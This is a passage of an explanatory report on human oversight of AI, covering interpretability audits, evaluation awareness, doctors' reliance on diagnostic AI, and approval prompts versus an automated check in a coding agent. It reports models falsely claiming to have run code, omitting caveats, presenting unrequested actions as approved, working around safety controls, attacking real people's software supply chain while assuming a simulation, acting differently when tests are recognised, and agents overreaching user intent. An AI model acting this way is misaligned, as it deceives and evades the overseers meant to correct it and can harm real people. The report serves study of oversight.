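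Instructing the model not to ask unnecessary questions led the simulated overseer to intervene more often. Among the episodes it had time to watch, interventions rose from 67 to 80, from 65 to 66 and from 72 to 82. With steering, they fell to 9, 0 and 2. Steering can therefore sometimes fix a specific fault that an obvious instruction makes worse. This doesn't overturn the *AxBench* result, because the researchers tried only one wording on one small model, and a better prompt or a more capable model might have done well.

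Steering also introduced some errors. Out of about 100 requests that really were ambiguous, the agent went ahead without asking on 11 instead of 8, 8 instead of 6, and 9 instead of 5. These new errors are far fewer than the failures that steering removed, but they are worse, because an agent that guesses may send the wrong draft to the wrong person, while a needless question only wastes a moment.

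In four of the five models, the activations correctly distinguished clear requests from ambiguous ones even when the agent asked a needless question, so the study ruled out misreading as the cause in those models. Pushing that signal further towards "clear" in two of them removed at most one question in 74. Training the four models to recognise ambiguity better would therefore have targeted an ability they already had. In the fifth model, Phi-4, the needless questions did seem to reflect real uncertainty about the request.

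### Where permanent edits failed

The researchers could not reliably work out how to edit the right layers even after locating them. After the local edit, gemma no longer asked any questions, even when a request could not be understood without one. Mistral-Nemo lost most of its useful questions, and OLMo-3 lost 12 to 15 out of about 100, above the researchers' limit of 10. On Phi-4, the edit failed at first but passed when the researchers repeated the whole procedure.

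Training all the layers on the same corrections was usually safer, but on Qwen it removed too many useful questions in every run and made the model repeat questions the user had already answered. The researchers twice wrote down a rule for predicting which kind of edit would work on a new model, and both rules failed. An organisation that wants to edit a model this way therefore has to measure how the edit changed good behaviour as well as bad.

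The five models came from a screen of 13 model families. The researchers kept only those that sometimes asked a question and sometimes acted when given a clear request, because they needed both kinds of episode to compare. Their agent handled one-line requests about three items, so the results may not carry over to agents that do longer, more varied work.

Some faults come from a model's input rather than its internals, and checking the input takes much less work than inspecting the internals. Zavattari and colleagues first meant to study agents that repeated a question after receiving the answer, which happened in 45–67% of episodes across three models. The software had been leaving the agent's earlier question out of its input. Once the software included it, the fault disappeared in both models that they retested.

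### Inspection in release reports

AI companies now examine the internals of their models before release. A common alternative is to read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but this may be becoming less informative. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, which OpenAI says it did not intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026), a release report for two Claude models, ranks Claude Mythos 5.1 among the models the company has tested that are best at controlling what appears in their written reasoning.

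For that report, Anthropic used a tool called a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary English. An investigator built from Claude read transcripts together with these descriptions and looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

In one conversation, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that the new version won decisively in its runs, although it couldn't run code. The tool's description at those words was that the model "never actually ran it in the session". The investigator also found cases where a model left out a caveat that its internal state marked as important, or took an action the user hadn't requested and presented it as approved.

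Anthropic did not consider any of these findings a sign of significant misalignment. The findings came mostly from transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, and all the activations came from an early version of the model, so they show what kinds of mismatch exist but not how common those mismatches are in the version people use. Companies decide in their internal reviews how much weight to give such findings when deciding whether to release a model.

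### Wrong explanations and unread transcripts

The browser-game example is convincing because the model had no way to run the game, so anyone can confirm the finding without the tool. Other findings are harder to check. In a long simulated conversation with a lonely user, the model behaved well, and the tool described the model's activations as representing an exercise that someone would grade, although no one in the conversation had mentioned grading. The description may be right, and much later the possibility of a test came up briefly in the model's written reasoning. But the description is also machine-generated text, so it could be plausible and still be false.

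Zavattari and colleagues found clearly misleading labels when they applied a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features to gemma. Some features were specific to the decision to ask, and their automatic labels described them as detectors of choice and lack of clarity. An overseer who read those labels would naturally assume that these features caused the needless questions, but changing them altered none of 78 decisions. Ten other features predicted almost perfectly whether the model would ask, yet changing those altered only 7 of the 78, so a feature can predict a behaviour very well without having much influence on it. The researchers used only the mild push, which did little on gemma even with the full direction, so a stronger one might have done more.

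There is also far too much to read. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 ran about 4,100 investigations, most of them containing many conversations, and every token in every conversation has its own activation at each layer. If a problem occurs in a share p of transcripts, someone who reads n of them at random has a probability of

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

of meeting it at least once. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a person who read 500 random outputs would have about a 5% chance of seeing a single case. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 30,000.

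People therefore rely on other AI models to choose what they read. Mills cites a researcher who analysed an OpenAI model's break-in at the AI library Hugging Face and concluded that people cannot realistically monitor agents without more AI. This selection makes review possible, but a reviewer who sees only the selected cases will miss whatever the selecting model misses. The selecting model may also be biased. Mythos 5.1 graded a bad transcript more leniently when Anthropic told it that another copy of Claude had written the transcript, though by only 0.1 points out of 10.

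### When a model recognises a test

Most inspection uses test conversations, and a model may behave differently in a test than in real use. If it has learned to tell the two apart, the features behind some harmful behaviour may stay inactive during inspection.

Recent models increasingly treat their situation as a possible test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines figures that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. An AI judge scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models.

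Inspection is useful because it can detect awareness that never appears in the model's text. But the 43% figure does not show whether the model behaved better or worse because of that awareness, and cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of the effect. Researchers could use steering to estimate it by weakening the direction associated with tests, running the same scenarios again and comparing the behaviour. The comparison would be less reliable if weakening the direction also disturbed something else in the model, because that could change the behaviour too.

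Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

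Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model has recognised the test, but bad behaviour should not be excused on the same grounds. In July 2026, during one of AISI's own security tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

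## Doctors reading scans and diagnoses alongside AI

Researchers have run randomised trials of doctors working with AI, including one with more than 100,000 women. *Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, finds that for tasks such as reading images, the strongest evidence of benefit comes from breast screening and colonoscopy. In breast screening, radiologists working with an AI system found more cancers with far fewer readings. In smaller trials, researchers deliberately gave doctors wrong advice, and many followed it.

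### How the MASAI trial divided the work

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. If they suspect cancer, they recall the woman for more tests. A second reader finds some cancers that the first misses, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could pick out the mammograms that most need a second reader.

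In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the system could also mark suspicious spots on the image. Radiologists saw the score from the start, but they read the images before they switched on the marks. The system flagged about 1% of examinations as extra high risk, and the researchers told radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

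The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the scores, expecting them to raise fewer false alarms when they knew that cancer was unlikely and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was likely. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, call this a "beneficial bias". The bias helps only when the scores are accurate. If the system gives a cancer a score of 2, the only radiologist who reads that mammogram will have seen a score indicating that cancer is unlikely.

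Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading. The same 16 radiologists read images for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's they would read.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
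| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. But finding more cancers at screening does not prove that a programme misses fewer dangerous ones, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of the last screening.

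Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The result narrowly met that standard but did not rule out a smaller increase. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless presents the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, more accurately calls that reduction nonsignificant.

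Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% (338 of 420) in the AI group and 73.8% (262 of 355) in the control group. This difference overstates the improvement if the aim is to prevent later diagnoses. Randomisation should have given the groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Apart from chance, the likely reason is that AI-supported screening found tumours that would otherwise have been found at a later screening or not at all. Hernström and colleagues found that the extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and that low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase. This suggests that the extra cancers were found earlier rather than being harmless, but only later screening rounds can show whether that is right.

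The radiologists often overrode the system, recalling only 38.9% of the women it flagged as extra high risk despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, the system flagged 490, and the radiologists recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 as well could have raised the number of false alarms in the AI group by almost half, from 617 to as many as 918. Some of the 301 may have had cancers that nobody could yet confirm, so the recall figures do not show how often the radiologists were wrong to override the system.

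No group in the trial had its mammograms read by AI alone, so the results support the combination of scores, marks and radiologists but cannot show how much of the benefit came from people correcting the system. The results also come from one country, one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced. Many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

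### Moving the score threshold

A screening programme can change the score at which a second radiologist reads the mammogram. Lång and colleagues published the number of examinations and cancers at each score for the first 80,000 women, which makes it possible to estimate the cost. Of the 39,996 women in the AI group, 2,875 had a score of 10 and so needed a second reading. Another 306 had no score because the software failed, and two radiologists read those as usual. Difficult cases also went to 1,584 consensus meetings, each with two radiologists. The total was

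39,996 + 2,875 + 306 + (2 × 1,584) = 46,345 readings,

or 44.3% fewer than in the other group. A second reading for every score of 9 would add 3,212 readings and reduce the saving to about 40%. Including every score of 8 would add another 3,139 and reduce it to about 37%.

It is uncertain how many more cancers this would find, because nobody gave those mammograms a second reading. If a second radiologist increased the number of cancers found by 10% at every score, the programme would need about 1,400 extra readings to find one more cancer at score 9, where single readers found 23. It would need about 4,500 at score 8, where they found seven, and about 51,000 at scores 1 to 7, where they found only six in 30,464 examinations. A second reader's time is far more useful near the top of the scale, though the trial does not show that the cutoff for a second reading belongs exactly between 9 and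 10.

A programme could save much more work by letting the AI system clear low-scoring mammograms without any radiologist. That would turn a human in the loop into a human who never sees most of the cases. Applied to the same women, such a rule would have had these effects:

| Scores that no radiologist reads | Readings saved | Cancers lost that radiologists found | False alarms avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
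| 1–5 | 24,196 | 4 | 178 |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 253 |
| 1–8 | 33,603 | 13 | 311 |
| 1–9 | 36,815 | 36 | 404 |

Up to a score of 7, the programme would miss one cancer for about every 5,000 readings it saved. Moving the threshold from 8 to 9 would save 3,212 more readings and miss 23 more cancers, or one for every 140 readings. Someone still has to decide whether saving 30,000 readings justifies missing six women's cancers, and that decision cannot be derived from the AI system's accuracy. Gommers told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing radiologists, since at least one person read every mammogram.

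The table counts only cancers found by radiologists, who may have looked less carefully at images with low scores. It also leaves out interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of past mammograms, found that about 55% of interval cancers had scored below 10 at the earlier screening.

The meaning of a score can also change. The developer had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score, but in the Swedish trial 21% scored 1 and only 7% scored 10. Software updates can shift the scores again. The older version, used in MASAI, gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. The proportion of interval cancers with that score did not improve. A hospital that keeps its threshold at 10 after an update is in effect using a different rule, so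 it needs to recount the examinations and cancers on each side of the threshold.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

AI errors are rare in ordinary screening, so researchers who want to measure how often doctors catch them have to plant some. Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Each radiologist rated mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion while seeing a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten AI ratings were all correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

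| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

The last column is the catch rate, and 100% minus the middle column is the false-override rate. Because 30% of the suggestions were wrong, copying every one would have given a 30% error rate. The least experienced radiologists did worse than that, at about 38%, and the most experienced did barely better, at about 29%. The most experienced group had only five radiologists. Few hospitals would buy a system that was wrong 30% of the time, but the same radiologists would have compared even less favorably with a more accurate one.

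Familiarity with AI might help doctors catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, while for the other half the researchers put serious errors into three of the six.

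Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. The average score was 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Half of the recommendations in the flawed set were sound, so the loss on the three affected cases may have been nearer 28 points. The participating doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

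Doctors could choose whether to use ChatGPT, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it does not show that the course was useless. It also had no group without AI, so some of the 14-point difference may reflect help that the group whose AI made errors did not receive, rather than harm from the errors.

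In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. They told participants that the AI system had been 96% accurate in validation, then made it less accurate as the experiment went on. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

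Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the system because they changed some of its correct outputs. In the other three blocks they did better than the system but worse than people without its advice. This last comparison was possible because half of the participants classified each recording before they saw the recommendation. The accuracy of those first answers did not change significantly over the session, so tiredness is an unlikely cause of the decline.

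In the final block every recommendation was wrong, so the 58% is also the catch rate. That is poor, because guessing between the two answers would catch half. The researchers had also given participants an extra clue in that block by pairing each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, although the mismatch may have confused them. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

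Real malfunctions may develop more slowly, or come and go. Doctors would also have the patient in front of them and other test results to compare with the heart sound. But they would be busier, and nobody would ask them to concentrate on 40 recordings in a quiet room.

### Is it a bias toward machines?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who work on diagnostic reasoning, disagree with the usual interpretation of these trials. They think the trials show how wrong information affects diagnosis in general, and give no evidence of a special bias toward machines. Wrong advice from a colleague may also mislead a doctor. To show that the source matters, an experiment has to give people the same wrong advice but label it as coming from different sources, which none of the three trials above did.

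*Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an older experiment in which researchers showed chest X-rays, along with advice, to radiologists and to doctors in internal and emergency medicine. They varied whether the advice was right and whether it appeared to come from an AI system or a fellow radiologist. Wrong advice misled doctors under either label, especially those with less expertise in X-rays. This supports the objection that wrong advice misleads people whether or not they think it came from an AI. Greek teachers, however, corrected overly harsh marks less when they believed an AI had given them, so the label seems to matter only for some people and tasks.

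The objection changes what the trials prove about psychology more than what they imply for patients, because a doctor who accepts a false diagnosis without enough checking has failed as an overseer wherever the diagnosis came from. The cause still matters when a hospital chooses a remedy. Teaching doctors to be sceptical of machines might be enough if the problem was that they trusted machines too much. But if any confident, plausible claim can mislead doctors, they need evidence that doesn't depend on the claim, which the 20-hour course in Pakistan could not have supplied.

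A widely used AI system can misread one kind of X-ray in hundreds of hospitals, whereas a colleague who makes the same mistake misleads the people nearby. Two doctors who consult the system separately may also take their agreement as confirmation.

### Forming one's own view first

The most common proposal is to have doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the system's. This should keep the system's answer from becoming their starting point and give them something to compare it with. Schlicker and colleagues tested this and found that it didn't help. Over the four blocks, the group that answered first and the group that saw the recommendation first performed about equally. In the last block, those who answered first scored 52% and the others 65%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. With 24 people in each group, a gap that size in a single block could be chance.

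Some arithmetic suggests why a first answer may not be enough. Imagine a doctor who classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly and believes that the system is 96% accurate. Assume that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, one of them must be right, and the probability that it is the system is

(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86.

Siding with the system is then the sensible choice. If the system's true accuracy has dropped to 60%, the same calculation gives 0.27, and the doctor should usually keep their own answer. The doctor's mistake is relying on an outdated accuracy figure, and answering independently first doesn't correct it. Answering first could help correct it over time if the doctor noticed that disagreements were becoming more common and blamed the system. Schlicker and colleagues found signs of the reverse. Participants who answered first became less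 confident in their own unaided answers, though these were no less accurate, and their self-confidence fell sooner than their trust in the system.

Doctors can also make mistakes by rejecting correct AI advice. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy Across Clinician Experience* had clinicians diagnose images of the ear, then see an AI recommendation and give a final answer. In 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 338. When they rejected a recommendation that differed from their own diagnosis, they were right only 32% of the time. But when their initial diagnosis was right and the system was wrong, they gave up the correct diagnosis about three times in ten. Because the system was usually right, deferring to it more often would have raised the average score but also let more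 of its errors through.

When the AI is a language model, the order of advice also matters because the doctor's answer can influence the model. In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis of a case with theirs. Doctors averaged 85% when they saw the model's analysis first, 82% when they answered first, and 75% without AI. The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant overall, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the model's analysis first did significantly better than those who answered first.

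In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the model answered first, and 48% of the time when the doctor answered first and typed those diagnoses in. The model appears to have based its "second opinion" partly on the doctor's. A hospital that wants an independent check should therefore have the doctor and the model each answer without seeing the other's work. The trial provides little evidence about how doctors respond to wrong advice, because the researchers didn't plant any and the model alone scored as high as the doctors it was helping.

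### Telling doctors when to doubt

Another approach is to warn doctors about particular recommendations. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the trial in Pakistan, tested this with 72 AI-trained doctors. They received six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also received a "nudge" that reported ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. The ratings and lights were based on the average judgment of three language models from different families.

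Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be substantial or very small. Everyone in that group got both parts of the nudge, so the trial can't show which one worked, but other evidence suggests it was the rating of individual recommendations. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a study that compared five ways of telling 272 participants about an AI system's performance. Telling them its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but telling them how it had done on similar past cases did, especially when the system was confident and wrong. The information about past cases did not make participants feel that they understood the system better.

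The traffic light depends partly on AI, since three other models checked ChatGPT's answers and showed the doctor where to look. That may be a good use of AI, but planted errors are a favourable test for it. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's answers, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. When a model makes a mistake without such tampering, perhaps because a disease is rare or a case description is misleading, models trained on similar material may make the same mistake and show a green light. A doctor who has learned to rely on the light would then be less likely to look further.

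Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than the doctor at the bedside to notice a malfunction, because they can track a system's results across many patients. Confirmed diagnoses would make this much easier than it was for the people in the experiment, who had to judge the system without knowing the right answers. Someone who checked ten outputs against confirmed diagnoses and found four errors would have good reason to investigate, because a system that was still 90% accurate would make four or more errors in ten only about 1.3% of the time. But confirmation can take weeks, or two years for an interval cancer, and a fault can do a lot of harm in the meantime.

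### Whether routine use erodes skill

All of these safeguards assume that doctors can still make the diagnosis themselves. Bainbridge's warning that skills fade without use led researchers to ask what happens to doctors who work with AI every day. Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026), in *Chest auscultation*, worry that doctors will become worse at listening to hearts and lungs as digital stethoscopes take over interpreting the sounds. They suggest that doctors maintain their skills by comparing the stethoscope's interpretation with what they hear.

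The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. After that, doctors used AI or worked without it depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the change.

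Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall of six percentage points remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the fall.

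The study's main weakness is that AI was not the only thing that changed between the two periods it compares. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and that the heavier workload could itself have made doctors miss more. The detection rate was also lower in the 734 later examinations that used AI, at 25.3% of patients compared with 28.4% in the earlier period. Unless the system made detection worse even while it was running, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed with everyone.

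Lack of practice is also a doubtful explanation for such a quick change. The doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. They may instead have got used to waiting for the system to mark growths, and searched less actively when it was off. That habit might reverse faster than a loss of skill. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, keep their workloads equal, and test both groups without AI at intervals.

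## Approval prompts in a coding agent

Claude Code is an AI agent from Anthropic that writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, the agent by default needed the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file. That month, Anthropic published an experiment in which each of 1,053 paid testers saw one dangerous command among the ordinary ones, and 86% approved it. In the same announcement, the company made an automated check the default on most of its subscription plans.

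### How people answer the prompts

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test. The agent can read files without asking. Before it runs a command that could change something, such as one that deletes a folder, the program pauses and shows the programmer the command. The command runs only if the programmer approves it; otherwise the agent has to find another way or ask what to do. The agent can also present a plan for the whole job, which the programmer accepts or rejects.

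Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. Neither figure proves that people approve without reading. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a user who read every prompt and refused only the dangerous commands would still approve 99.9% of prompts.

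Users' settings are better evidence that they want to avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose programming language such as Python. A Python rule is nearly as broad as allowing everything, because the agent can write a Python program to do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off. Without an automated check, many users would probably have let the agent run commands unchecked.

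In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 34% of participating software practitioners said they had become less careful with permission requests over time.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

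Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each step (in the loop), so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong (on the loop). The company advised policymakers against requiring approval of every action, which it expected to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

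The interruptions are weak evidence that these users keep the agent safe. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that experienced users do not intervene much more often than less experienced users, and they still interrupt only 9% of turns. Among all users, the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Those interruptions may improve the work without preventing any harm. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

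Someone who relies on interrupting the agent has to watch it. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes. That is longer than people can effectively watch a source where little happens, which Bainbridge put at half an hour. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already deleted the database.

### One dangerous command among many

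In the August experiment, the researchers knew which command was dangerous, so they could measure whether testers caught it, which they could not do from usage data. A research vendor recruited the testers for a coding study and gave them a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

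The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
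| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either a human refusal or an automated block is enough to stop a command, the human and the automated check together catch 943 commands (89.6%). The check alone catches 937 (89.0%), and the human alone catches 143.

The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed, where a second reviewer would have been most useful. If their refusals had been unrelated to the check's decisions, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Perhaps some commands were hard for both people and software to recognize as harmful.

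The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's block rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after many similar requests. However, Anthropic does not report whether the vendor randomised when the dangerous command appeared, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses. If every tester had been as alert as those early in a session, they would have caught about 179 commands and still missed the other 874, so enforced breaks alone would not have made them good overseers.

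### What the automated check can and cannot judge

The automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, uses a language model to judge each action that could do real damage. Reading files and editing files inside the project usually don't need to be judged. Anthropic describes a two-stage process for other actions. A fast filter decides whether to allow or block each action, erring towards blocking, and the model then reasons at more length about those the filter flagged. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

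In an early evaluation on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5%. A wrong block usually causes little disruption, because the agent receives the reason and tries another route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The same evaluation included 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the check missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses the company examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's shared history, and the check has to infer whether the user meant that.

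The testers in the experiment had no such advantage because they were not working on their own code. They could not know that a folder held the only copy of a month's work, or that a database belonged to another team. Allegheny's call screeners corrected bad scores partly because they had information that the model lacked, and programmers working on their own projects also know some things that the model does not. Anthropic collected the 52 actions partly from cases that employees had denied, so people do refuse some real overreach. But the collection cannot be used to calculate how often people catch overreach, because it leaves out any that an employee approved and nobody noticed later.

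The testers also risked no real damage by approving a command. Someone who assumes that a test environment is disposable may reasonably approve a command that they would refuse at work. But the testers knew that they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have made refusal more likely. It is hard to say which effect was larger, so 13.6% is a poor estimate for programmers at work.

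Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when users let the agent work longer. It reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, the independent programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval does not produce safe behaviour, but notes that the check still missed 11% of the commands and would like more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims.

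An independent experiment with a different kind of agent found much better human performance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the day's assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the tasks required.

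These participants saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third of the prompts concerned overreach. By the formula given earlier, their review cut the share of wrong outcomes from 39% to about 19%. The overreach was milder than the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, and some participants may have welcomed it, since most let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The two catch rates are therefore not directly comparable, but they suggest that how well people review an agent depends heavily on how often they have to do it and whether they understand the question.

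Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. The company had earlier written that auto mode was arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully checked every action. The recommendation is consistent with the experiment if carefully reviewing a few important commands differs from answering a stream of prompts. It probably does, but the experiment did not test careful review, so it does not show whether users who follow the recommendation will catch most of the errors.

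### Harm in real sessions

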